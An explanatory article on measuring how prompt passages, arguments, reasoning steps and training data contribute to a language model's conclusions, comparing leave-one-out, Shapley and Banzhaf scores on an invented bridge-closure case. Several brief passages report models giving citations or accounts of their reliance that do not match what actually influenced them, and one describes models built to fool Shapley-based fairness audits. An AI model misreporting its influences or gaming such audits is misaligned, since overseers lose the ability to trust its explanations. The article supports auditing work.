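# Measuring how much individual arguments and sources contribute to an AI's conclusions

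## What it means for a source or argument to contribute to an AI's conclusion

In research on artificial intelligence, attribution means tracing a model's output back to what led to it, such as a document, an argument, a step of reasoning, or a training example. The result is usually a number for each of these that measures how different the conclusion would have been without it. Researchers also use the word for finding sources that support a statement, which is a separate task and needs different methods.

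### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a chatbot's answer, software repeatedly runs the model, picks one token and adds it to the text. The starting text, called the prompt, can include instructions, a question, documents and the earlier turns of a conversation.

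Because the model outputs probabilities, a researcher can measure how likely it is to give an answer even if it never gives that answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the earlier tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Long answers therefore have tiny probabilities, so researchers mostly use their logarithms, called log-probabilities, which turn the product into a sum. In log-probability, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is the same size as a rise from 0.40 to 0.80 (about 0.69, with natural logarithms), even though the first is one percentage point and the second is forty.

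The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. After training, the model no longer has access to the text, but the weights retain much of its content, which is why a model can name the capital of Germany when the prompt contains only the question. For recent or private facts, many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers.

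### Four routes of influence

Influence on a conclusion can therefore come through the prompt or through the weights. It helps to split things a little further.

The most obvious way for a source to contribute to an AI's conclusion is through text supplied to the model, such as retrieved passages, pasted files or search tool output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, gave the name *context attribution* to scoring each part of that text by its importance to the response. The parts can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or words, depending on what the scores are for.

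Other parties' arguments also arrive as text in the prompt, so a technical account would not separate them from documents. They deserve a separate heading because the party making the argument has a view and may be trying to persuade the model of it. That party might be a user who hints at the answer, a debater, or a second AI system. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same question and suggested answer several times, changing only how the answer was presented, such as the user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. They tested whether the model could correctly report its dependence on each.

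The third route is the model's own reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every later token can depend on those steps. A bad early step can therefore affect the conclusion, just as a bad document can. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats attribution to these steps as a separate task, called thought attribution, and scores them alongside the supplied text.

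Training data can also contribute to an AI's conclusion. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) distinguishes context attribution, which studies how input passages affect a response, from training data attribution, which studies how training examples affect predictions. Researchers can't delete a training example from a finished model the way they can delete a paragraph from a prompt, so they need different methods to measure its contribution.

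We use *item* to mean anything that can influence a conclusion by any of these routes, such as a passage, an argument, a reasoning step or a training example.

The routes overlap, which makes a source's contribution hard to measure. If a passage in the prompt contains a fact that the model already learned in training, deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, so the passage scores near zero, just as an irrelevant one would. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page for pandas, a programming library, which correctly states that a certain command works in version 1. A user who wants to check the model's answer needs that page, but its score can make it look disposable.

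Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them a bit more) on a body of text and compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages in a prompt before and after. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical. They count this against the methods because they argue that a passage that helps with the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. Another interpretation is that the lower score is correct if the fine-tuned model depends less on the passage, and the mistake is treating the score as a measure of the passage's quality.

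### Support and dependence

That disagreement involves the distinction between support and dependence. A source *supports* a conclusion if it gives evidence for it. The conclusion *depends* on the source if removing the source would change the conclusion. The *counterfactual contribution* of a source or argument is how much the model's conclusion would differ if that item were absent or different in some specified way. The direct way to measure this is ablation, which means removing or masking the item and running the model again.

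A user writes, "I think it's Canberra, but what is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers Canberra. The user cannot tell from the reply whether the model would have answered Canberra without the suggestion, because the wording could be the same either way. If it would have, the user has something like a second opinion, but if the model answered Canberra only because the user did, the reply adds no evidence, however confident it sounds.

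Zhou and colleagues turn this into a test. They run the model with the suggestion and record the answer, then run it four times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer the first time and gives it at most once in the four reruns, the suggestion counts as influential. If the suggested answer turns up in three or four of the reruns, or the model never adopted it in the first place, the suggestion counts as non-influential. Two out of four is too close to call, and they drop the case. (Asking the model what it relied on would be cheaper, but most of the eleven frontier models they tried rarely owned up to influential suggestions.)

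The test is deliberately coarse and counts a suggestion as influential only if the model switches to the suggested answer. It misses a suggestion that moves the model from fairly sure to nearly certain of the same answer. It also misses a suggestion so wrong that the model corrects it and changes its answer to something else. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measure changes in answers and make no claim about what goes on inside the model. Using probabilities instead of final answers would detect both effects, but it would also count small shifts that no user would notice.

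A statement can also depend on a source that doesn't support it. Suppose a model misreads a sentence in a document and makes a false statement as a result. Nothing in the prompt supports the statement, so a search for supporting sources finds nothing. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, a method that looks for causes would find the misread sentence, which is what a person fixing the error would want to see.

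*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the search for sources that support a model's output *corroborative* attribution and the search for sources that caused it *contributive* attribution. The paper argues that some users need both. A lawyer who has a model draft a document needs sources showing that the draft complies with local law, whether or not those sources were in the training data. The lawyer may also need to know which training documents the draft borrows from, which a list of statutes would not show.

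Chatbot citations are where people most often confuse a source that supports an answer with one that influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers Berlin, and cites a retrieved document that names Berlin. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and attached the document afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

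They also looked for signs of this in Command R+, a model trained for RAG. They took short phrases from answers the model had already given, pasted them into other documents and asked again. When the model repeated a pasted phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before. A phrase pasted in without context is not evidence for the answer, so these citations look as if the model chose them by matching words after it had produced the answer. This inference is indirect, though, and rests on one older model. The test doesn't rule out that the pasted phrase had some effect on the answer.

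### A bridge and three documents

A single invented case is enough to show why dividing up credit is hard. A city has to decide whether to close a bridge, and an official puts the question to a judge model, meaning a language model whose task is to give a verdict. The prompt contains three sources:

- A, an inspection report that describes cracks in the supports
- B, a news article that repeats the report's findings
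- C, the bridge's maintenance log

The model gives the verdict "close" a probability of 0.20 when the prompt contains none of the sources and 0.90 when it contains all three.

The value function v(S) is the probability of "close" when the prompt contains only the sources in the set S. In this case, v(∅) = 0.20 and v({A, B, C}) = 0.90, so the counterfactual contribution of the three sources together is 0.70. The other 0.20 comes from the wording of the question and from whatever the model learned in training about bridges and about officials who ask whether to close them.

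Removing one source at a time may not show how much A and B contributed to the 0.70, because both describe the same cracks. If we remove only A, the cracks are still in B, so the probability may hardly change. The same is true if we remove only B. Going by these two runs, neither the report nor the article made any difference. But if we remove both, the prompt no longer contains the finding about the cracks, and the verdict may change.

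Adding the sources one at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on the order. Whichever of A and B is added first gets all the credit for the cracks, since the other then adds nothing new. If B is first, the newspaper gets the credit and the inspectors get none. Nothing in the model's behaviour makes one order correct. Running the model on all eight subsets of the three sources helps because a rule can then average over the possible orders, but someone still has to choose the rule.

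"Without A" can also mean two things. It can mean that the report is deleted from the prompt, which leaves the article in place, or that the inspection never happened, in which case there would have been no article. On the second reading, A deserves all the credit for the information about the cracks, including B's share. Rerunning the model cannot reveal this, because the link between A and B lies outside the prompt.

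Duplicates like this are common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents collected to answer a single query tend to overlap in content, as one would expect when a search engine picks them for their shared topic. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about one in five questions in a standard set about long documents depended on a fact that also appeared somewhere other than the place the benchmark's makers had marked. Human reviewers then found copies that this count had missed, which suggests the true figure is nearer one in three. The rate was highest for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions.

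Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that the bridge case does not distinguish: whether the answer changes when one passage is removed, whether it changes when every copy of the fact is removed, and which copy the model used. They tested the first two on four models, using pages that always repeated the fact. When they masked only the marked passage, 76–94% of the correct answers survived, compared with 20–53% when they masked every copy they had found. So for roughly half of the correct answers (41–56%, depending on the model), the passage would have counted as unnecessary under the single-passage test, although the answer depended on the fact in it. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), but the gap was large in all four models. Masking cannot show which copy the model used, because if A and B both state the fact, removing A, B or both gives the same results whichever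 one the model drew on.

A careful human reader gives a second source little weight once it turns out to be copied from the first, but a model may not. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, GroupQA, in which paraphrased repetition flipped a model's answer more readily than the same number of diverse documents did, as if repetition were consensus. In another experiment, CUE-R, a word-for-word duplicate left overall correctness unchanged. B might therefore add nothing to the judge's verdict or quite a lot, and comparing the probability with A alone to the probability with A and B together would show which. If B does add something, the verdict depends on it, even though the evidence for closing the bridge is no stronger than before.

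What matters about a contribution depends on who is asking. An auditor wants to know whether the article changed the verdict at all, because anyone who can get a story printed twice could manipulate a judge model that responds to repetition. An overseer, the official who has to act on the verdict, cares more about whether the model answered "close" because of the cracks or because of something irrelevant in the log. Developers want to find the passage that led to a bad answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their scores to help check statements, remove unhelpful text from prompts and detect text planted by an attacker. Publishers want to be paid for what their text adds, but the newspaper and the inspectors would disagree about what B added.

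## Deciding what to remove, what to score and how often to run the model

Dividing up the 0.70 in the bridge case requires first deciding what counts as one item, what the prompt should look like without it, and what to measure in the model's answer. These choices can change which sources get the credit.

### What counts as one item

Scoring single tokens gives the finest detail and can show which figure or name mattered. But removing one token often breaks the sentence around it, and removing "not" reverses the meaning. Removing whole sentences mostly avoids these problems. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use sentences in most of their experiments, and a user can check one in a few seconds. But if an inspection report repeats its mention of the cracks in three sentences, each can score near zero even when the report is the only source in the prompt.

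Whole documents have less of this problem and need fewer runs, but their scores can't show which part of a document mattered. If the scores decide who gets paid, it makes sense to score each publisher by removing all its documents together, so that they can't mask each other's effect. *MAXSHAPLEY* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) scores information providers in order to pay them fairly.

Arguments are harder to mark off, because one argument can run over several paragraphs or share a paragraph with others. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, mostly work with whole submissions. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had split, had four models write submissions for each side, and gave a judge model one submission from each side. This method can show that one advocate wins more often than another, but finding out which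 point won the case takes further experiments.

### What the prompt looks like without the item

Deletion is the simplest counterfactual. Deleting a document shows roughly what would have happened if the search had missed it. This works badly when the remaining text refers to what was deleted. Suppose the bridge's maintenance log also had an entry reading "Engineer told of the cracks in the inspection report". If we delete the report, the log still mentions it and includes its main finding. The same problem comes up very often when we delete individual sentences, because a sentence like "They run through both supports" means little without the one before it.

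Putting neutral text in the gap, such as "document removed", keeps the other documents in their places, but it also tells the model that something is missing. That matters because models are bad at noticing silent deletions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested them on exactly this and found that a visible placeholder helped. After a silent deletion, a model usually just carries on. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), researchers deleted examples from linguistics puzzles and told the models to abstain if they no longer had enough to go on. The models almost never did. (Accuracy fell only slightly, largely because many of the deleted examples were redundant.)

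The third option is to rewrite the item, as researchers also do with training examples. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether the facts in a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its weights. They picked a number, such as a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer, changed it to a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. They discarded answers that gave both numbers or neither. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

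Abbas and colleagues then checked whether deletion could separate the same two groups, claims from memory and claims from the passages. On one of the models, ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, did no better than guessing. Given one claim from each group, it ranked them correctly 51% of the time. Leave-one-out scores ranked them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Abbas and colleagues think this is because deleting a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once, whereas a false date forces the model to choose. Neither method was designed for this task, so the result doesn't show that they fail at the tasks they were designed for.

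Rewriting passages can also skew the results. At first Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have "2029" in its text, and a model that took the year from the title appeared to have remembered it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of claims from memory. The rate also depends on how far the date is moved. For one model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave both dates and disputed the source in about a quarter of cases.

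Rewriting an item to state the opposite also does more than remove it. If we change the inspection report to declare the supports sound, we take away evidence for closing the bridge and add evidence for keeping it open. The probability of "close" might then drop below the 0.20 that the model gives with no sources. Scores from rewriting are therefore not comparable with scores from deletion.

### Removal from the prompt and removal from the web

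If the model is a search agent, which writes its own search queries and reads the results, we also have to decide which later steps to rerun. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, deleted one document at a time from what an agent had read and reran everything after that point. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model given only that document could not answer, but the agent needed the name for its next search. If the researchers had kept the original later searches and their results, the passage with Lingle's party would have stayed in the prompt, and the deletion might have had no effect.

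Across 23,322 such deletions, the effect of removing a document had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much that document helped a model that read no others. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn that only 3.3% of the documents helped when read alone, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

Rerunning the agent can also lower a document's score, because the agent may find a substitute. In *DeepStress* (2026), some agents responded to degraded documents by narrowing their queries or looking for particular sources, while others hardly adapted, so one agent might easily replace a document that another could not do without. The choice of what to rerun also affects how well errors can be located. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) compares two ways of locating an error that researchers had planted in an agent's second search step. Repairing one step while keeping the rest of the recorded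 run fixed identified the right step in 59% of 51 failures, while regenerating everything after the repair did so in 14%.

Even a full rerun differs from taking a page off the web. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues left the agent with one document fewer, whereas a search engine would replace the missing page with the next result, which might well be a copy. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, replayed frozen search transcripts and changed only how documents appeared in them. They note that this method cannot measure whether a publisher's edit would change what the search engine returns or what the agent searches for next. To measure the effect of withdrawing its pages, a publisher needs someone to run the search engine without them.

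### What to measure in the answer

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can hold the original answer fixed and compute its log-probability with and without the item. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this, and so does the tool in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, which scores each output token separately. This method takes one run per condition, involves no random sampling and detects small shifts in the answer's probability.

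The researcher can also score a single statement by computing its probability given the part of the answer that comes before it. This can mislead if the answer has already mentioned the cracks, because "close" may stay likely after we delete every source about them, since the model can still read about them in its own answer. But scoring too much text makes the result less clear. Abbas and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with and without the passages. They could tell memory from context in 79% of pairs on average when they looked only at the disputed number, but in 67% to 70% when they used the whole sentence, where only about one token in a dozen carried the number.

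Many companies don't give outsiders these probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) offers substitutes that need only text, such as how similar the new answer is to the original, or whether one implies the other.

A newly generated verdict is closer to what a user sees. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models to take a side on contested issues, with and without arguments in the prompt, and counted how often they chose each side. This method needs a rule for handling refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time with no arguments in the prompt, but stopped refusing when the prompt contained any. Excluding refusals would discard most of the runs without arguments, while including them would credit an argument for getting the model to answer at all.

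For open-ended answers, Patel and colleagues have a judge model grade quality from 0 to 1. An item's score then measures how much it improves the answer. A false document that turned a right answer into a wrong one would have a negative score, even though it determined the answer.

These measures can give very different results. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, a model with four relevant sources answered that the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and named two of her memoirs. When they added an irrelevant source, the model gave almost the same answer in slightly different words. The judge model graded the original answer 0.3 and the new one 1.0, and repeated those grades in all ten runs. The irrelevant source therefore contributed 0.7 when measured by the grade but nothing when measured by the verdict.

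Scoring by log-probability and scoring by verdict can also rank items differently. An item that raises the probability of "close" from 0.60 to 0.95 increases the log-probability by 0.46, more than twice the 0.20 increase from an item that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55. But if the software always picks the likelier verdict, only the second item changes the verdict.

### How many runs

Chatbot software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When Selvam and Ghosh reran identical prompts, whether the model cited a given document changed 15% of the time. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Patel and colleagues still got small differences with it at zero.

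Suppose the model gives a verdict with probability p when the item is present and q when it is absent, and we run each condition n times. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (p(1−p) + q(1−q))/n, and a 95% interval has a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side. When p and q are both near 0.5, p(1−p) and q(1−q) are each about 0.25, so the margin is about 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For a margin of 0.10 we need n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.10)², or about 192 runs of each condition. A margin of 0.05 takes four times as many. Probabilities further from 0.5 need fewer runs. If p is 0.90 and q is 0.20, a margin of 0.10 takes about 96 runs of each condition.

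Triedman and Shmatikov ran each condition 90 times per issue (15 times for each of six phrasings), which gives a margin of error of about 0.15 near the middle of the range. The four reruns in Zhou and colleagues' removal test can detect only large shifts. If the verdict is one word and its probability is available, repeated runs are unnecessary unless the model writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning varies from run to run.

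Running the model more times on one question makes the result for that question more precise, but doesn't show whether it applies to other questions. Selvam and Ghosh estimate that random sampling caused 45% of the variance in the effects they measured and that real differences between questions caused the rest. On those figures, running every prompt twice would cut the variance of the average effect by about 22%, while using twice as many questions would halve it.

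### Why both orders

More runs don't reduce position effects. Suppose a judge model picks argument X with probability 0.70 when X comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, an average of 0.60. If we always put X first, we will measure about 0.70, and extra runs will only narrow the uncertainty around that figure. The comparisons in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) always put the reference answer first, so they can't rule out this kind of bias. To correct for it, we can run both orders equally often, 96 times each if we need 192 runs.

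Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties for 20 judge set-ups, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up. The rate was highest for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, even though the party presented first won 51% of the time. An even split between positions therefore doesn't prove that order has no effect.

Some of those changes are ordinary randomness. If a judge gives one of two verdicts with probability p on each run, regardless of the order of the arguments, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1−p). The set-ups whose verdicts changed least often, at 11%, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of them gave its usual verdict 92% of the time when it had no arguments to read. At that rate, two runs would disagree up to 15% of the time, so the order of the arguments may have contributed little to the 11%.

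*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this formula to separate randomness from position bias. The rate 2p(1−p) never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks whatever comes first with probability q changes its winner at a rate of q² + (1−q)² when the order is swapped, which is never below 50%. A rate well above 50% therefore points to position bias, while a lower rate could come from either cause. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had rates from 24% to 53%, most of which either cause could explain. Repeating the same order would show how much of the change is random.

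Verdicts that change between the two orders are unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that they matched the reference answer 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% for verdicts that stayed the same. Evaluators usually count such a pair as a tie, which removes the position effect but also weakens real preferences.

Ten documents can be arranged in over 3.6 million orders, so researchers shuffle them at random instead of testing every order. Deleting the first document also moves all the others up, so its score combines the effect of losing its content with the effect of the move.

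Ordinary logs are a poor guide to position effects because search engines put better pages first. In Selvam and Ghosh's data, the agent cited 85% of documents that first appeared at the top of the search results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped matched documents and changed nothing else, the higher place raised the citation rate by 8 percentage points. The same test on a fresh set of pairs found no effect.

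### The no-source baseline

If the judge model in the bridge case output "close" 95% of the time with no sources, instead of 20%, the sources together could raise that rate by at most five percentage points. Baselines that high are common. Triedman and Shmatikov found that in 39% of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model chose one side at least 95% of the time before it was given any arguments.

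Unless we subtract the score the model gets with no documents, sources also get credit for what the model already knew. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored how well a model's answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.017 with a single document and 0.012 with none, so about 70% of the single-document score didn't come from the document.

The baseline shows what the model can answer without passages, but the model may not rely on the same information when it has them. In Abbas and colleagues' study, one model could give the original number for 220 claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those claims when given one.

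### What to report

Selvam and Ghosh set a good example for record-keeping. They store a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does, and check before every run that only the intended part has changed. Versions matter as well: Suttle and Lillis had to repeat earlier trials on a newer Gemini model because the original was no longer available. For someone else to reproduce a set of attribution scores, the report has to state:

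- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and any reasoning budget
- the full prompt and the text of every item, or hashes where copyright prevents publication
- the unit, the rule for splitting text into units, and any items grouped together
- the counterfactual, including any replacement text and the treatment of titles, copies and cross-references
- which steps stayed frozen and which ran again, especially searches
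- the outcome measure, with the grader's version and instructions if a model did the grading
- the rule for refusals and unclear answers, and how many there were
- the orders in which the items appeared, and the results for each order if there were only two
- the result with no sources
- the number of questions, the number of runs per condition, and the interval around each score

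## Choosing a rule for dividing credit

Suppose we have run the judge model in the bridge case on every subset of the three sources and found these probabilities of "close":

| Sources in the prompt | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The inspection report (A) and the news article (B) each raise the probability to 0.80, and having both raises it no further. The maintenance log (C) has no effect on its own but adds 0.10 once the model has read about the cracks. Perhaps the log shows that repairs are overdue, which matters only if there is damage to repair.

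The usual rules for turning these eight numbers into scores disagree.

### Three formulas

The three most common rules all use an item's marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is how much the value changes when item i joins a subset S of the other items.

The leave-one-out score uses a single marginal contribution, the one where all the other items are already present. If N is the set of all items:

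LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

The Shapley value comes from Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a group of cooperating players. It averages an item's marginal contribution over every order in which the items could be added. For n items:

φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three items it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S is a particular single item and 1/3 when S is both other items. These orders are only a way of counting, so the documents can keep their usual places in the prompt. (Patel and colleagues also give a version in which the prompt follows the order of adding, which averages over position effects too.)

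The Banzhaf value counts every subset equally, as in the formula given in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026):

β(i) = [ 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ] × Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

An item's Banzhaf value is the expected effect of adding it to the prompt when a fair coin toss decides whether each other item is included.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values belong to a family called semivalues. A semivalue averages an item's marginal contributions over all subsets of each size, then takes a weighted average of those averages across sizes (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026, *Seeing Through Distractions*). The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, while the Banzhaf value gives more weight to middle sizes because there are more subsets of those sizes. With ten sources, subsets of three to six of the other nine get 82% of the weight under Banzhaf and 40% under Shapley. Leave-one-out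 puts all its weight on the largest size.

### The bridge case in numbers

A adds 0.60 to an empty prompt, 0 to one with only B, 0.70 to one with only C, and 0 to one with both. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.60/3 + 0/6 + 0.70/6 + 0/3 = 0.317, and its Banzhaf value is (0.60 + 0 + 0.70 + 0)/4 = 0.325. B's scores are the same. C adds 0 to an empty prompt and 0.10 to a prompt with A, B or both, so its Shapley value is 0.10/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.10/3 = 0.067 and its Banzhaf value is 0.30/4 = 0.075.

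| Rule | A (report) | B (article) | C (log) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shapley | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.067 | 0.70 |
| Banzhaf | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.725 |

The leave-one-out scores correctly measure the effect of removing only one source, but the two zeros don't justify deleting both A and B, which would lower the probability to 0.20. Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of two items that have a value of 0 separately and 1 together. Removing either one reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, and the scores sum to twice the total value.

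Shapley values divide the 0.70 exactly, which is useful for sharing out a fixed sum. They are less useful for choosing which sources to keep. A and B have the highest Shapley values but together give 0.80, whereas A and C give 0.90. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same point about choosing inputs for statistical models, since an input can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known.

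Here the Banzhaf values sum to more than the 0.70 available, so they don't divide the credit, but they are good for ranking. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* notes that their rankings are often similar to Shapley's. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which is about valuing training data, proves that of all the semivalues, Banzhaf's rankings take the most noise to overturn. This robustness is an advantage when each v(S) comes from only a few runs of a model whose answers vary randomly.

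### What the axioms demand of sources

*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) points out that averaging over orders is justified because no other rule satisfies the same four axioms, and that the orders themselves are mainly a convenient way to remember the formula.

*Efficiency* means that the scores sum to the total above the no-source baseline, v(N) − v(∅), which is 0.70 in the bridge case.

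*Symmetry* means that two sources get the same score if they add the same amount to every subset of the others. The newspaper therefore gets the same score as the inspectors, although the inspectors did the work.

The *null player* axiom requires zero credit for a source that never changes the value, whatever else is in the prompt. A restaurant menu that the search returned by mistake would probably qualify. The log doesn't qualify, because it adds 0.10 to the value when the report is also in the prompt.

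*Additivity* means that if the value function is the sum of two others, each source's score is the sum of its scores under the two. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives the example of grading an answer for correctness and for faithfulness, scoring the sentences in the prompt on each, and adding the results. Additivity would also let a publisher add up its scores over a thousand questions.

Leave-one-out and Banzhaf satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Shapley can also fail efficiency if the model's answers are random. For example, the formula uses v({A}) both as the value after A joins an empty prompt and as the value before B joins A. Naudot and colleagues show that if we sample a fresh answer for each use, the two values can differ and so fail to cancel. Storing one value per subset and reusing it makes the scores add up again, though a stored value can still be a bad estimate.

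### Redundancy and synergy

Nothing in A's score of 0.317 tells a reader that B could have taken its place. For that we need an interaction score, which measures how much two items do together beyond what they do separately. For items i and j and a subset S of the others, it starts from

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) defines the Shapley interaction index as a weighted average of Δ(S) over all such subsets. With three items, the empty set and the set containing only the third item each have a weight of one half. For A and B, Δ is −0.60 without the log and −0.70 with it, so the index is −0.65. For A and C, Δ is 0.10 without the article and 0 with it, so the index is 0.05. The index for B and C is also 0.05.

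A negative index means redundancy and a positive one means synergy. Zero means no interaction *on average*, as *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) notes, so synergy in some prompts could be cancelling out redundancy in others.

Negative scores are also ambiguous because they don't show whether two items substitute for each other or one switches the other off, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026). Suppose we replace the news article B with a letter in which the inspectors withdraw their report. The probability stays at 0.20 whether the letter is given alone or with the report. Then Δ(∅) = 0.20 − 0.80 − 0.20 + 0.20 = −0.60, the same as for the article. The two cases differ in v({B}), which is 0.80 for the article and 0.20 for the letter.

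Scoring each word separately can miss effects that come from combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores of their own, although the praise comes from the combination. The paper also tests how well different methods predict a model's output after random parts of the input are masked. On long inputs, including interactions improved the predictions by up to 20% over single scores. Earlier interaction methods could handle inputs with only about 20 parts. SPEX handles about 1,000, but it assumes that only a few combinations matter.

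### Objections to Shapley scores

The official's judge model read all three sources, but all of A's 0.317 comes from prompts that leave out the article. The official never used those prompts, so a critic can fairly ask how they are relevant to this verdict. But A and B are each redundant when the other is present, so any rule restricted to the actual prompt has to give both zero, and a rule that gives them credit has to consider prompts that never occurred.

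That reply is weaker when the imagined inputs are unlike anything the model normally sees. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this. They built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a Shapley-based method generates, so the explanations looked fair. This seems less of a worry when removing whole documents than when removing half the words in a sentence, since a prompt with two documents instead of three is ordinary.

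Averaging can also credit something that does harm in the case being examined. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an image classifier given a picture of a stove with a fire in it. When enough of the rest of the picture was visible, adding the fire lowered the classifier's score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still got a Shapley value of 3.60, because it raised the score when little else was visible.

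They propose the least core as a complement. This rule also divides the total, but it gives every subset of items at least what that subset could achieve alone, if possible. If not, every subset may fall short by up to the same amount, which is kept as small as possible. In the bridge case, A and B could each achieve 0.60 alone, but there is only 0.70 to share. The smallest possible shortfall is 0.30, which gives A 0.30, B 0.30 and C 0.10. Under this rule, no item can score more than its leave-one-out score plus the shortfall, which limits the credit for something harmful. The fire's score fell to 0.85 but remained above zero.

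Another objection is that the scores depend on which items we list separately, even when the model and prompt stay the same. If we score A and B as one item, the pair gets 0.65 and the log gets 0.05. If we score them separately, they get a total of 0.633 and the log gets 0.067. Kumar and colleagues raise this problem for duplicated inputs. It also matters for payment, because it may give people who supply sources a reason to duplicate them.

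One fix, from Frye and colleagues, is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The article (B) exists because of the report (A), so we would keep only the three orders in which A comes before B. A then gets 0.633, B gets 0 and C gets 0.067. This suits anyone who thinks the inspectors deserve the credit for finding the cracks, but it gives up symmetry and requires knowing who copied whom.

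The axioms are open to dispute. Kumar and colleagues quote two game theorists who call additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Without additivity, we could give null players nothing and split the credit equally among the other players. Each of our three sources would then get 0.233, and the other three axioms would still hold. Only additivity rules out this equal split, which gives the log as much credit as the report. *ESENSC* (2026) instead adds a condition, information parsimony, that the Shapley value fails when there are four or more items, and arrives at a different rule.

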